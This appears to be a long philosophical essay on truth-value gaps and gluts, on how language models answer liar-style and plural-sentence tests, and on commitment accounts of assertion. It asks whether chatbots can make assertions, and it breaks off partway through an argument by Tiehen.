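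The learner's rule has the same limitation. In 1975 Kripke could assume that the learner already spoke a meaningful language, because he was explaining only what she gains when she adds "true" to it. The sceptic he introduced in 1982 questioned that assumption. If English speakers' other words have definite meanings, the schema and the general principles largely fix the meaning of "true", and a model can inherit that meaning.

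### The point of calling something true

In a 1959 essay, the philosopher Michael Dummett compared truth to winning a game. Someone could learn exactly which chess positions count as wins for White without learning that players try to win, and she still wouldn't know what winning is. Dummett thought an account of truth likewise has to include the fact that people aim to make true statements, and a list of the conditions under which sentences are true leaves that out.

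A follower of Horwich can reply that the aim belongs to assertion. People should say that Canberra is the capital only if it is the capital, that snow is white only if snow is white, and so on. These rules don't contain the word "true", but the word lets us state them all at once by saying that people should assert only what is true. Perhaps it matters little whether we include this aim in the meaning of "true" or in the practice of assertion, since a competent adult has learned both.

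It is less safe to assume that a language model with one also has the other. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Mahrad Almotahari points out that Frankfurt's bullshitter understands how truth ought to regulate what people assert, but doesn't care. He argues that current models are incapable of cooperative speech and so may lack even this understanding, which casts doubt on whether they know what their words mean.

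Models can at least describe the aim. They can explain that a witness should say only what is true, and they usually call a false statement a mistake. Almotahari presumably means more than that, since a person might recite the rule about witnesses without letting it affect what she says. A system can also be guided by an aim without understanding it. A chess program reliably plays winning moves, but few people would say that it understands winning. Even if a developer trained a model to say only true things, the model might not understand truth.

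### What "neither" and "both" would mean

A sentence that is neither true nor false is a truth-value gap. At the smallest fixed point of Kripke's construction, the liar is a gap. Other philosophers, notably Graham Priest, think that the liar is a glut, meaning that it is both true and false. They accept that some contradictions are true, and use a "paraconsistent" logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every other sentence, because otherwise they would have to accept every sentence, including "Sydney is the capital of Australia".

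It is hard to call a sentence a gap without contradicting oneself. By the schema, "*p*" is true if and only if *p*, and we normally take "*p*" to be false if and only if not *p*. Someone who says that "*p*" is neither true nor false is therefore committed to both not *p* and not not *p*. To avoid the contradiction, she must give up either her claim or her unrestricted acceptance of the schema.

Kripke's learner avoids the contradiction by not saying whether the liar is true. If she said that the liar is not true, she would be asserting the liar, and her rule would require her to call it true. Kripke acknowledged that we can say the liar is not true only in a richer language that describes the one he constructed. A model that answers "Neither" to a question about the liar therefore isn't using "true" as Kripke's learner does within her own language. It may be describing that language from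 outside, as a logician would, or it may have picked the most suitable of the answers it was offered.

### Solvable circles

The circular sets of statements that Bae gave to models in October 2026 can be solved step by step. In the smallest example, A is "B is true", B is "C is false", and C is "A is false and B is true". If A is true, then B is true, so C is false. This is consistent, because C includes the false claim that A is false. If A is false, then B is false, so C is true. But if C is true, then B is true, which is a contradiction. The only solution is that A and B are true and C is false.

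Kripke's rounds would never produce this solution. A cannot be given a value before B, B before C, or C before A and B, so all three stay undecided at the smallest fixed point. They have the values in the solution at a larger fixed point. Walsh's tautology-teller also has a possible truth value that the rounds cannot reach. A speaker who had learned "true" in Kripke's way could reasonably decline to give any of the three sentences a truth value, but she would have no reason to call them contradictory.

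Bae tested circles of four to six statements. For each circle with exactly one solution, Bae made a matching set without the circle by replacing some of the references with their values in the solution. In the small example, replacing C's remarks about A and B with the constants FALSE and TRUE would make C false straight away. B's value would then follow from C's, and A's from B's. The four open models got 32% of the circles right and 72% of the matching sets. The 31-point difference in how often they called the two kinds inconsistent is an average. The difference was 57.1 points for Gemma-2-9B and 43.8 for Llama-3.3-70B, but only 11.6 for each of the other two, and for one of those it could have been due to chance.

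The models might have been responding only to difficulty. To check, Bae rewrote the same problems as lists of logical conditions with no statements about truth. The lists were harder, and the models got only 18% of them right, yet they called the circles inconsistent 36.4 percentage points more often than the lists. Bae concludes that the models treat a circle they cannot settle as a sign of contradiction. This gives the right answer for the liar but fails for every circle that has a solution.

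Two features of the experiment count against reading this habit as a mistaken view of truth. First, the prompt told the models to "Use classical Boolean values, with no third truth value", and asked them to choose between TRUE, FALSE, UNDERDETERMINED and INCONSISTENT, so a model that regarded the circle as a truth-value gap had no way to say so. Second, the effect was no smaller in the version with on/off registers (32.1 points, compared with 29.9 for statements about truth), so the habit isn't specific to the word "true".

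Bae also tried a small set of self-referential sentences in ordinary English. One model, Qwen3-VL-8B, called every liar inconsistent and every truth-teller underdetermined, as a logician would under the same instructions. But it also called all eight sentences like "Both are the case: this very sentence is true; this very sentence is false" inconsistent. Under the classical rules, such a sentence is false, because no sentence can be both true and false. The model had confused a sentence that contradicts itself with one that cannot be given a truth value. People easily make the same mistake, and it doesn't suggest that they mean something unusual by "true".

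Individual answers were also less stable than the averages. When Bae reran 256 problems with the same prompts, but one at a time instead of in batches, only 175 answers stayed the same. But the difference between circles and matching sets remained. An average over many such problems can therefore reveal a disposition even when a single answer would be poor evidence of one.

### Patients who partly improved

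The liar is an unusual sentence, and a speaker's ordinary use of "true" may not have prepared her for it. Her view about truth-value gaps might show more clearly in her judgments of the sentences that Nakshbandi and colleagues used, such as "The patients improved" when three of five did. Adults often judge both this sentence and "The patients didn't improve" neither completely true nor completely false. The seven open models in the October 2026 study rarely answered "Neither" for both, and they most often judged the negative sentence "False".

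This wasn't because the models had failed to understand the scenarios. They were right at least 96% of the time about "All the patients improved" and "Not all the patients improved", and at least 95% of the time about sentences with "the patients" when all or none of them had improved. They answered "Neither" to 40% of the positive sentences and only 8% of the negative ones.

Nakshbandi and colleagues then asked the models to reason step by step. When a model judged the positive sentence false, its explanation restated the sentence as a claim that all members of the group had the property in 92% of cases. For the negative sentence, 48% of explanations restated it as a claim that none of them had the property. Nakshbandi and colleagues infer that the models know when each sentence is true, but err by treating whatever is not true as false. The prompt mentioned "all", "some" and "none", which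 may have encouraged these restatements.

But calling both sentences false may be correct. If "The patients improved" means that all of them did and "The patients didn't improve" means that none of them did, both sentences are false when three of five improved, and there is no gap. The second sentence would then not be the plain denial of the first, and both could be false, as "Everyone left" and "No one left" can be. Semanticists who believe in the gap have arguments against this analysis. Still, if a model consistently answered "False" to both, its answers would match one side of a dispute about plurals, and it could be using "true" the same way as anyone else.

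The models' answers were too inconsistent to support even that reading. Nakshbandi and colleagues told them the rule that a sentence about "the patients" is neither true nor false when it holds for only some of them. Yi-1.5 then answered "Neither" to both sentences in 56% of scenarios, up from 1%, while Llama-3.1 called both sentences false in 99%, up from 54%. Asking the models to list the members of the group before judging raised the average rate of double "Neither" answers from 5% to 14%, while asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1%. If these models had a view about truth-value gaps before they were given the rule, small changes in the instructions were enough to override it.

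### Asking separately whether a claim can be verified and refuted

A question with the options "true", "false" and "neither" makes a model choose a single verdict. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) gave a model a question with a proposed answer and asked, in separate prompts, whether it could verify the answer and whether it could refute it. A model that can verify the answer but not refute it has accepted it, and one that can refute it but not verify it has rejected it. Being able to do both looks like a glut, and being able to do neither looks like a gap.

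The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on factual and scientific questions. The three larger models classified about 30% of the answers as ones they could both verify and refute, and about 11% as ones they could neither verify nor refute. The three smaller models classified a similar share as both, and about 20% as neither.

Allen and colleagues used questions with known answers and chose equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, so a verdict of "both" on 30% of them doesn't show that those answers are both true and false. They read "neither" as a sign that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, and "both" as a sign that its knowledge is inconsistent. The accuracy scores support this. The larger models gave a definite verdict on 58% of the general-knowledge questions, and those verdicts scored 0.736 on a measure that weights true and false verdicts equally.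 When the same models had to call each answer either true or false, they scored 0.657. So the models tended to answer "both" where they were less reliable.

Whether a model's double answers look like gaps or gluts may also depend on the model family. With one kind of prompt, the GPT models gave "both" for 59.0% of the general-knowledge answers and "neither" for about 0.1%, while the Claude models gave "both" for 19.6% and "neither" for 30.4%. Allen and colleagues take this to show that Claude is more cautious, and they hold that "both" answers reflect contradictions in the model's knowledge that no rewording could remove.

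Caution could explain more of the difference than they allow. Suppose two models have equally mixed evidence about whether a footballer was born in Lyon. One uses "verified" or "refuted" whenever it finds any support for that verdict, so it uses both. The other requires strong evidence for either verdict, so it uses neither. The models have the same knowledge and differ only in how much evidence they treat the words as requiring. A prompt that asks a model to refute a claim may also lead it to look for objections it would otherwise ignore.

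One of their "neither" answers is also hard to explain by ignorance. A model could neither verify nor refute the claim that the discovery of America took place in 1492, because there are different perspectives on who discovered it. Allen and colleagues describe this as incomplete knowledge. But the model might know everything relevant about Columbus, the Norse voyages and the people who already lived there, and still be unsure whether "discovery" is the right word. The problem would then be in the sentence, as it is with the patients.

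Allen and colleagues also used a paraconsistent logic to combine a model with a program that reasons about the safety of medicines. The program's rules sometimes implied claims that the model could refute, such as that an opioid is not addictive. The system recorded 92 such conflicts and kept working. A "glut" here is a disagreement between two sources of information. The logic stops the mistake from spreading until somebody corrects it, without requiring anyone to believe that the drug is both addictive and not addictive.

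### When an answer shows a view of truth

The third answer can also come from the prompt. *Is the Ladder Measurable?* (2026) describes tests in which models from six leading families gave each statement separate degrees of truth and falsity, as in "neutrosophic" logic, which also allows for a degree of indeterminacy. Answers counted as strongly contradictory only if the degrees of truth and falsity added up to more than 1. This happened for 22.3% of answers about ethical conflicts and 4.6% of the others, and all six models showed the same ordering. The pattern disappeared entirely when the researchers removed the neutrosophic framing from the prompt, though telling the models that the degrees need not add up to 1 had made little difference. The way the whole question was posed therefore seems to have produced the pattern, rather than a shared view that ethical dilemmas involve gluts.

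According to Bae, Maikel Leyva's 2026 preprint, *Before Reading a "Neither" or a "Both"*, sets out a calibration protocol to test whether separate answers about truth and falsity, including answers about the liar, can be read as gaps or gluts. Some calibration is clearly necessary. If a model says that it can both verify and refute that Canberra is the capital of Australia, we can't learn anything about the liar when the model answers "both" about it.

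Ignorance is probably the easiest alternative to rule out, because more information should remove it. A model that answers "Neither" about a footballer's birthplace should change its answer once it is given his birth certificate. In the scenario with the patients, the model already has the exact number who improved, so a lack of facts doesn't explain an answer of "Neither".

To rule out the effect of wording, researchers can ask a model the same thing without using the words "true", "false" or "neither". Suppose Ann bets that the patients will improve, Ben bets that they won't, and three of the five do. Researchers could ask the model how the bookmaker should settle the bets. If it treats both predictions as false, it should answer that Ann and Ben both lose. If it treats neither as true or false, it has some reason to suggest returning their money. Bookmakers have other reasons for their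 rules, so one such answer would prove little. But if the model's answers about bets, promises and newspaper corrections all fitted the verdict it gives when asked directly, the wording of one prompt would no longer explain them.

A model's view of truth should also affect what it infers. Someone who thinks the liar sentence is neither true nor false will not conclude that it is false just because she cannot call it true. Someone who thinks it is both will accept the sentence and its negation, but will refuse to infer an unrelated falsehood from them, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A model that has only learned to write "both" after the word "paradox" might make either inference. Even a model that avoided them might be repeating training text about Kripke or Priest, much as the models that judged Moore's sentences may have been. New sentences of a kind that philosophers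 haven't discussed would therefore be better evidence than the liar.

We shouldn't expect too much from these tests, because many people who use "true" competently have no view about the liar, and the rest disagree. The schema doesn't settle how to treat the liar, and Kripke's rule leaves open even whether the truth-teller is true. A model whose answers change with the prompt may have no view of its own, but it can still mean by "true" what English speakers mean.

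A glut is harder to tell from plain inconsistency, because in both cases the model has accepted a sentence and its negation. A researcher can show the model both answers and ask it to explain them. Priest would defend both and give his reasons. A model that had said it could both verify and refute that a footballer was born in Lyon ought to withdraw at least one of the claims. If it keeps both and reasons from whichever suits the next question, it is not treating either as a claim it must defend or withdraw.

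## How people attribute commitments to a speaker

If a woman tells her friends that a footballer was born in Lyon, and later that he was born in Nice, she has to give up one of the claims. Her friends can see this without knowing which claim she believes. She made herself answerable for each claim by asserting it. Several philosophers think that to assert something is to make oneself answerable for it, though they disagree about what being answerable involves.

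### Blame and reasons

The idea goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. In a 1903 lecture he took the affidavit, a statement sworn before a notary, as an especially clear case of assertion. Someone who swears a false affidavit can expect to be penalized. Peirce thought that every assertion works like this, though the penalty is usually milder. Shapiro (2018) reports in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion* that Peirce held that a person who asserts something false loses some of her reputation for truthfulness.

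Shapiro objects that the threat of a penalty does not explain why speakers owe each other reasons. Suppose a detective declares that he will eat his hat if Smith turns out innocent. He faces a penalty if he is wrong, but when a colleague asks for evidence of Smith's guilt, he can apparently reply, "Just wait and you'll see." If he had asserted that Smith is guilty, he would owe the colleague reasons.

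Brandom makes this duty central. On his account, a speaker who asserts something takes on responsibility for justifying it when someone challenges her. She also authorizes her listeners to repeat the claim and to refer challengers back to her. She can meet a challenge by citing supporting claims, pointing out that she saw the thing herself, or naming the person who told her. She can also withdraw the claim or show that the challenger isn't entitled to the objection.

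Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, calls liability to blame "accountability" and the duty to answer challenges "discursive responsibility", and argues that a speaker can have either without the other. In one of his examples, a man at a dinner says he bets that two absent colleagues are in bed together. If somebody asks how he knows, he may reply that he was only guessing. But he knows why they are absent, because he never invited one of them and had begged the other to stay at the office and finish some paperwork. The other guests may therefore blame him for the false suggestion, although he owed them no proof of it. Conversely, a speaker who agrees to argue, in the spirit of Jonathan Swift's satire, that it is commendable to eat children has to answer objections, but nobody may blame her for saying something false.

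Assertion normally brings both responsibilities, but Marsili doesn't think they are enough to define it. He considers a type of sentence that the philosopher Peter Pagin devised: "I hereby commit myself to the following proposition: Socrates never existed." The speaker accepts blame if Socrates did exist and undertakes to defend the claim, yet she hasn't quite said that he never existed. She wouldn't contradict herself by adding that he did. Marsili therefore also requires the speaker to present the proposition as true, which means performing an act that is correct only if the proposition is true. On his definition, a speaker asserts something when she utters a sentence with that content and thereby presents it as true and takes on both responsibilities.

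People can become committed to claims they have not asserted, by implying them or by asserting something else that entails them. Showing that a speaker is committed to a claim therefore does not show that she asserted it. This holds even without Pagin's example. Marsili has some reservations about the example, and it is hard to imagine someone accepting every responsibility for a claim while declining to make it.

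### Keeping score on a bridge

Brandom describes conversation as a kind of scorekeeping. Each participant keeps a record of what every speaker is committed to and entitled to, and updates it whenever someone speaks. Suppose Samir is driving a ten-tonne lorry to a quarry and calls Olga, the manager, to ask about the bridge on the way. A careful listener would keep Olga's record as follows.

| What happens | What Olga is committed to | What Olga is entitled to |
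|---|---|---|
| Olga says that the bridge is safe for a ten-tonne lorry. | The bridge is safe for ten tonnes, and for anything lighter. | The same claims, by default, since nobody has objected. |
| Samir says that it isn't, because a sign gives the limit as 7.5 tonnes. | No change. | The claim about ten tonnes now needs a defence. |
| Olga replies that the council has strengthened the bridge since it put up the sign, and that the engineer's report gives the new limit as 18 tonnes. | Her first claim and both new ones. It follows that the bridge is also safe for 15 tonnes. | All of these, partly on the engineer's authority. |
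| Samir asks whether he could bring a 15-tonne lorry tomorrow, and Olga says that it would be too heavy. | The bridge is safe for 15 tonnes, and it is not. | Neither of these. Her support for the claim about ten tonnes is also in doubt. |
| Olga rereads the report, finds that 18 tonnes is the limit for another bridge, and takes back everything she said about what this one can carry. | The council has strengthened the bridge since it put up the sign. | The same claim, by default. |

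Samir's objection puts Olga's entitlement to her claim in question, but she is still committed to it and must answer him even though the claim is now in doubt. His objection is a challenge in Brandom's sense because it contradicts her and has some support of its own. If Samir had only asked, "How do you know?", it would not have counted as a challenge. Marsili finds this too restrictive, and he seems to be right, since a driver about to take ten tonnes across a river can reasonably expect an answer to that question.

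Olga's answer relies on the engineer. If the engineer had made a mistake, Olga's claim could have been false even though she was entitled to make it. Brandom distinguishes assessing whether a speaker is entitled to her claim from assessing whether things are as she says. After Olga's answer, Samir can tell another driver, Lena, that the bridge will take ten tonnes, and if Lena objects, he can refer her to Olga.

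In the fourth turn, Olga contradicts herself. A speaker who is committed to a claim isn't entitled to any claim incompatible with it, so Olga is entitled to neither of her claims about 15 tonnes until she gives one up. Her original claim about ten tonnes is consistent with either, but she had defended it by citing the 18-tonne limit, which she has now implicitly denied.

When Olga withdraws her claims, she does not become committed to the bridge being unsafe. Ball argues in *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory* that people can retract assertions only because an assertion creates a lasting state of commitment, which a retraction ends from that moment on. So if Samir had already crossed and damaged his lorry, he could still complain. He has to ring Lena himself, because he remains committed to what he told her and can no longer refer her to Olga. If Olga often makes claims lightly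 and drops them as soon as anyone objects, drivers will stop relying on what she says.

Olga might instead have said that the bridge was probably safe. *Brandom's deontic scorekeeping model and the assertive family* argues that Brandom's model cannot account for statements that commit a speaker less strongly than an assertion does. To cover them, the table would at least need another kind of entry. Marsili observes that when someone guesses, we can ask what makes her think so, but it is odd to ask whether she really knows.

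Brandom's critics have also pointed out that a speaker can run out of reasons. Ball imagines someone who asserts that there is a goldfinch in the yard and, when challenged, says that she can see it. If someone challenges that too, she may have nothing to add, but she needn't withdraw her claim. Ball concludes that asserting something obliges the speaker to know it. On this view, if Olga had made up her first answer, she would have been at fault as soon as she gave it, even if Samir never objected. Brandom can reply that it is usually inappropriate to challenge what someone plainly sees.

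Kissine (2008), in *Assertoric Commitments*, describes a speaker who says that John is a liar, admits that she can't explain why she thinks so, and adds that she would bet her life on it. Brandom counts this as an assertion, but only as an exception within a practice where speakers can usually justify what they say. Kissine asks why the same exception shouldn't cover someone who looks out at pouring rain and remarks ironically on the lovely weather. Marsili's extra condition excludes the ironic remark because the speaker isn't presenting it as true.

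### Commitments that the speaker has not noticed

Olga probably wasn't thinking about 15-tonne lorries when she cited the bridge's 18-tonne limit, and when Samir asked about one, she was disposed to say that it was too heavy. Her answer conflicted with a commitment she already had. A bridge that can carry 18 tonnes can carry 15, so she was committed to accepting the lorry when she cited the limit, even though nobody had mentioned it yet. A record of only her dispositions would include her accepting the limit and rejecting the lorry, but not the conflict between them.

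Brandom calls these "consequential commitments", and a speaker has infinitely many of them. Olga's claim about the limit also commits her to the bridge being safe for a lorry of 14.9 tonnes, one of 14.99 tonnes, and so on, including weights she will never consider. Shapiro notes that such unacknowledged commitments need not oblige the speaker to respond to challenges. They mainly limit what else the speaker is entitled to assert.

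Commitments therefore cover cases that dispositions do not, as the problem of finitude seemed to require of meaning. But this does not answer Kripke's sceptic. The consequence about 15 tonnes follows only if Olga means 18 by "eighteen", and the sceptic asks what makes it true that she does.

Because a speaker can fail to keep her commitments, her behaviour is evidence both of whether she made a commitment and of whether she is keeping it. Olga made one, since she was answering a sincere question in her own voice, not reading out somebody else's email or rehearsing a play. Her remark that 15 tonnes would be too heavy counts only as a failure to keep that commitment, because she had already committed herself to a limit of 18 tonnes. Similarly, if a man promises to return a ladder by Sunday and still has it in March, his neighbour will conclude that he broke his promise, not that he never made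 one.

Whether a speaker made a commitment is not completely independent of whether she keeps it. If Olga gave every driver a different answer, and didn't notice or care when they pointed this out, they would eventually stop treating her words as claims about the bridge. Kripke's teacher did much the same when she stopped saying that a pupil meant plus. A single lapse shows only that the speaker failed to keep a commitment, but if lapses are frequent enough and correction doesn't reduce them, they cast doubt on whether she made one.

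### Working out meaning and belief together

Samir could keep Olga's record because he already understood her. Quine asked how anyone could begin without that understanding. In his best-known example, a translator visits people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past and one of them says, "Gavagai." The translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions and noting when the speaker assents or dissents.

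The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached parts of a rabbit. The translation "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part" therefore fits all the speaker's answers equally well. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. Kripke's sceptic also denied that there is anything to find out, but he let Jones search her mind for evidence, while Quine admitted only observable behaviour and dispositions to it.

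This sort of indeterminacy may matter little for keeping score. If the speaker says "Gavagai" when there is no rabbit nearby, he is wrong on either translation. The translations would give different counts if he counted gavagais, since one rabbit has many parts, but a translator could then adjust her translation of the number words as well.

Quine's student Donald Davidson started from the sentences a speaker holds true and the circumstances in which she holds them true. Which sentences she holds true depends on both what she means by them and what she believes. An interpreter who doesn't understand the speaker can't know her beliefs in detail. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson concluded that the interpreter has to work out the meanings and some of the beliefs at the same time.

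Suppose a stranger is standing by the bridge, and an interpreter points to one lorry after another and asks, "Mel?" She assents whenever the lorry weighs ten tonnes or less, and dissents whenever it weighs more. At least three pairings of meaning and belief fit her answers:

- "Mel" means "can cross safely", and she believes that the bridge can carry ten tonnes.
- "Mel" means "may cross legally", and she believes that the legal limit is ten tonnes.
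- "Mel" means "would bring the bridge down", and she believes that lorries of up to ten tonnes would do so but heavier ones would not.

Davidson relied on a principle of charity to choose between such pairings, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides into principles of coherence and correspondence. Roughly, the interpreter should assume that the speaker's beliefs are mostly consistent with each other and mostly fit the world as the interpreter sees it. If the bridge's strength and its legal limit are both ten tonnes, the principle rules out the third pairing but not the second.

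The interpreter could wait until the council strengthens the bridge without changing the limit. If the stranger still denies that the word applies to a 12-tonne lorry, "legal" looks like the better translation. But perhaps she means "safe" and hasn't heard about the work, or doesn't trust the builders. Any new evidence about what she means is also evidence about what she believes.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, added desires to the problem. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what Karl would do in other circumstances, and asked what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis wasn't asking how an investigator could find this out. He wanted to know how the physical facts determine the answers, and he proposed six constraints:

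- Charity: Karl believes and wants what, in our opinion, he ought to, allowing for mistakes that we would have made with his evidence and training.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- Truthfulness: he and the people he talks to try to speak truly in his language, and expect this of one another.
- Generativity: a finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
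- Manifestation: his dispositions to speak normally reveal what he believes, unless he has some reason to hide it.
- Triangle: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

The constraint of rationalization could help us work out what the stranger means by "mel". Suppose she drives her own 12-tonne lorry across the bridge at night, when there are no police about. If "mel" means "safe", she has risked her life to save a few miles. Rationalization would favour "legal", since she would then have risked only a fine. Generativity counts against a quus-like meaning on which "mel" means "safe" for lorries built up to 2100 and something else for later ones. Like Lewis's later appeal to naturalness, it favours the more uniform of two meanings that fit the speaker's use.

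Lewis did not promise that the constraints would always narrow the possible interpretations to one. He assumed that the physical facts settle what Karl means to the extent that anything does, so where they don't settle it, there is no further fact to discover. In Lewis (1983), *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, he added that he had stated the problem too individualistically, as if Karl were the only one of his kind.

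Brandom's *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice* contrasts his own account with the interpretational model of rationality. On that model, an interpreter guided by charity has a reason to avoid attributing contradictory beliefs to Olga. He might decide that she had repeated the figure of 18 tonnes without taking it in and had never believed that the bridge could carry 15. On Brandom's account, a scorekeeper records that she is committed to both contradictory claims.

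The interpreter and the scorekeeper can both be right, because the interpreter is describing Olga's beliefs and the scorekeeper her commitments. If Olga had been lying to Samir all along, an interpreter might discover it by noticing that she never sent her own lorries over the bridge, but the scorekeeper's record would stay the same. The scorekeeper still needs interpretation, though, because he can't tell which of Olga's sentences contradict each other unless he knows what they mean.

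### A fact about the speaker or a status

When Samir says that Olga is committed to the bridge being safe, he may be describing her, as he would be if he said she was tall. Or he may be giving her a status, as an umpire does when he rules a batsman out.

The best argument for the second answer is that a speaker can withdraw a commitment without changing her beliefs or dispositions. If Olga says, "I take that back," she may go on privately believing that the bridge is safe, but Samir can no longer demand that she defend the claim. Similarly, a lender can cancel a debt without any change in the debtor. The commitment also seems to consist largely in what other people may do, such as asking Olga for reasons, relying on her word and blaming her if she is wrong. Shapiro describes commitment accounts as explaining commitment by the norms of a social practice rather than by the speaker's mental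 states or dispositions.

The case for the first answer is that people can be wrong about what someone is committed to. Suppose Samir writes down Olga's figure of 10 tonnes so badly that everyone at his depot reads it as 16. They will all hold her to a claim she never made, and when they learn what happened, they will say they were mistaken, not that she has stopped being committed to it. Unnoticed consequences of what people say also support this answer. Nobody had attributed to Olga any commitment about 15 tonnes until Samir asked about a 15-tonne lorry. If attributing commitments created them, she would have had no such commitment to contradict.

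The two answers fit together if a community's practice supplies the rules, and facts about the speaker determine how those rules apply to her. There would be no debts without a practice of lending, but whether Olga owes the garage £50 doesn't depend on what her neighbours think. On this view, Samir is reporting a fact about Olga's standing with other people, which someone who studied only Olga would not find. The view leaves open what determines which rules the practice has. Kripke's sceptical solution would not need a fact that determines this.

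Laurier (2021), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, doubts that Brandom has made the notion of a status clear enough. He argues that Brandom's comparison of commitment and entitlement to obligation and permission fails, and he questions whether commitment is a normative notion at all. He would explain how claims bear on one another by relating entitlements to the commitments that speakers acknowledge. Olga might still be at fault on such an account, because she acknowledged the 18-tonne limit, and that could be enough to remove her entitlement to say that 15 tonnes was too heavy.

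Even if commitment is a status, a community can't usefully give it to just anyone. Suppose Olga's four-year-old son answers the telephone and tells Samir that the bridge is safe. Samir understands the sentence, and it may well be true, but he would be foolish to rely on it and unfair to blame the boy if it were false. The drivers could agree to hold the boy responsible from now on, but he still couldn't tell them how he knew, see that what he had said also applied to a lighter lorry, or take it back when he learned that he was wrong.

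## Whether a model's assertions commit it to anything

Suppose Olga lets a chatbot answer the quarry's telephone in place of her four-year-old son. Samir asks about the bridge, and the chatbot answers that the bridge can carry ten tonnes. Unlike the boy, the chatbot can cite the engineer's report, agree that a lighter lorry may cross too, and withdraw the claim when Samir points out that the report is about another bridge. The reasons for not treating the boy as a speaker therefore don't apply to the chatbot. Philosophers who deny that it asserts anything need other grounds, and have proposed several.

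### The case for chatbot assertion

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. First, people use chatbots largely because their answers are often informative, so giving information is arguably part of what the answers are for. Second, chatbots seem to do different things with words. Users worry about false sentences in an answer to a factual question, but not in a short story they asked for. Third, chatbots behave much as asserters should, since they usually defend their claims, avoid blatant contradictions and retract claims that turn out to be unsupported.

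Williams and Bayne also take the objections seriously. An asserter may need to understand her words, have beliefs and intentions, keep track of what her listeners think, and be subject to the norms of assertion. They think chatbots partly meet many of these requirements, and compare them to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She seems to be doing something like what her older brother does when he says he went to the zoo, but she may only half understand the word, and she has no reputation for accuracy to protect. Williams and Bayne call such speakers "proto-asserters", and compare them to a child who can take a few steps but can't yet walk properly.

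On this view, a chatbot would come closer to full assertion if it understood more of its words, kept better track of what its listeners know, or had something to lose by being wrong.

Mitchell Green and Jan Michel doubt that a speech act can be partial, and for a single act they seem to be right, since Samir is either entitled to ask for reasons or he isn't. But a speaker might take on some commitments and not others. Under English law, a child must pay a reasonable price for necessaries such as food but isn't bound by most other contracts. Similarly, people could hold a chatbot to its answers about train times but not to its promises. Williams and Bayne don't say which commitments a proto-asserter would have, so their view doesn't settle whether Samir can complain.

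### Something to lose

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for assertion. The speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning they are supposed to describe how things are, and the people addressed must be able to sanction the speaker. The outputs of a model that has only learned to predict text have no descriptive function. Butlin and Viebahn allow that further training for correctness may supply one, but argue that nobody can sanction the resulting model.

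As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, listeners can sanction a speaker only if they keep track of her credibility, she is sensitive to their judgements, and losing credibility is bad for her. Users can keep track of a chatbot's reliability, and training on human ratings may make it sensitive to their judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for it. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses. The thermometer responds to complaints, but pressing the button doesn't punish it, and its readings still don't seem to be assertions.

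Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system would probably have interests only if it were conscious or cared about something in itself or its surroundings. If a model met that condition, their main objection would no longer apply.

The forum essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* similarly holds that people who publicly assert a claim should stake some reputation on it. Such a stake gives the listener some protection, but it need not belong to whatever produced the words. If drivers stop buying from the quarry after its chatbot misinforms them, Olga has a reason to make the chatbot accurate, even though it loses nothing itself.

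The requirement that a speaker have interests also fits blame better than it fits the duty to give reasons, and Marsili argued that a speaker can have either responsibility without the other. It makes little sense to blame something that can't be worse off for it. But Samir can ask the chatbot how it knows that the bridge is safe and reject the claim if the answer is poor, whether or not this leaves the chatbot worse off.

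According to Williams and Bayne, Reto Gubelmann denies that chatbots can form the intentions that assertion requires, and he also points to their lack of intrinsic interests. The title of his 2024 article says that speech acts are beyond language models "(For Now)", so a system with intentions and interests of its own might be able to perform them. Williams and Bayne reply that models may already have states that function partly as intentions do. Researchers have found patterns of internal activity that set a model a task, such as naming a country's capital, and can start or interrupt the task by changing those patterns. This evidence doesn't show that a model has aims of its own, because the dial on a washing machine also sets the machine a task.

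*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* treats the question as partly moral. Almotahari holds that a cooperative speaker has "discursive respect" for her listener: she takes proper account of the listener's purpose in the conversation and acts accordingly. When two people depend on each other's cooperation, each owes the other this respect, because otherwise one would be taking advantage of the other. So if a model had discursive respect for us, we would owe it the same.

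Someone who walks off while a friend is in the middle of a sentence owes the friend an explanation or an apology, but someone who closes a browser tab while a model is answering doesn't seem to owe the model either. Almotahari concludes that models lack discursive respect and therefore cannot speak cooperatively. He also thinks that assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge through cooperation, so on his view models can't assert either. His conclusion would change if disrespect could make models feel small, as it can people.

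We probably can't learn so much about a model from what we owe it. Perhaps we owe it nothing because closing the tab doesn't harm it, even though its answer was carefully fitted to what we wanted to know. Almotahari makes an exception for conversations with young children, who need not return an adult's respect because the adult is mostly responsible for making the conversation work. He might have to make another for a conversational partner that can't be wronged. He also uses "assertion" in a technical sense, for one way of passing on knowledge. If chatbots pass on knowledge in some other way, they might still be answerable for what they say.

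### Whether a speaker must think about minds

Justin Tiehen takes no position on whether models have intentions. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), argues that they can't have intentions about anybody's mental states:

1. A system can't learn causal relations from statistics unless it starts with some causal assumptions.
2. Standard language models learn from statistics and start with no such assumptions, so they don't understand causation.
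3. Understanding beliefs and desires requires a causal theory of them, which includes, for example, that they combine to cause actions.
4. So models don't understand what beliefs are.
5. To assert something, a speaker must intend to give her listener a belief by getting the listener to recognise that very intention.
6. So models can't assert anything.

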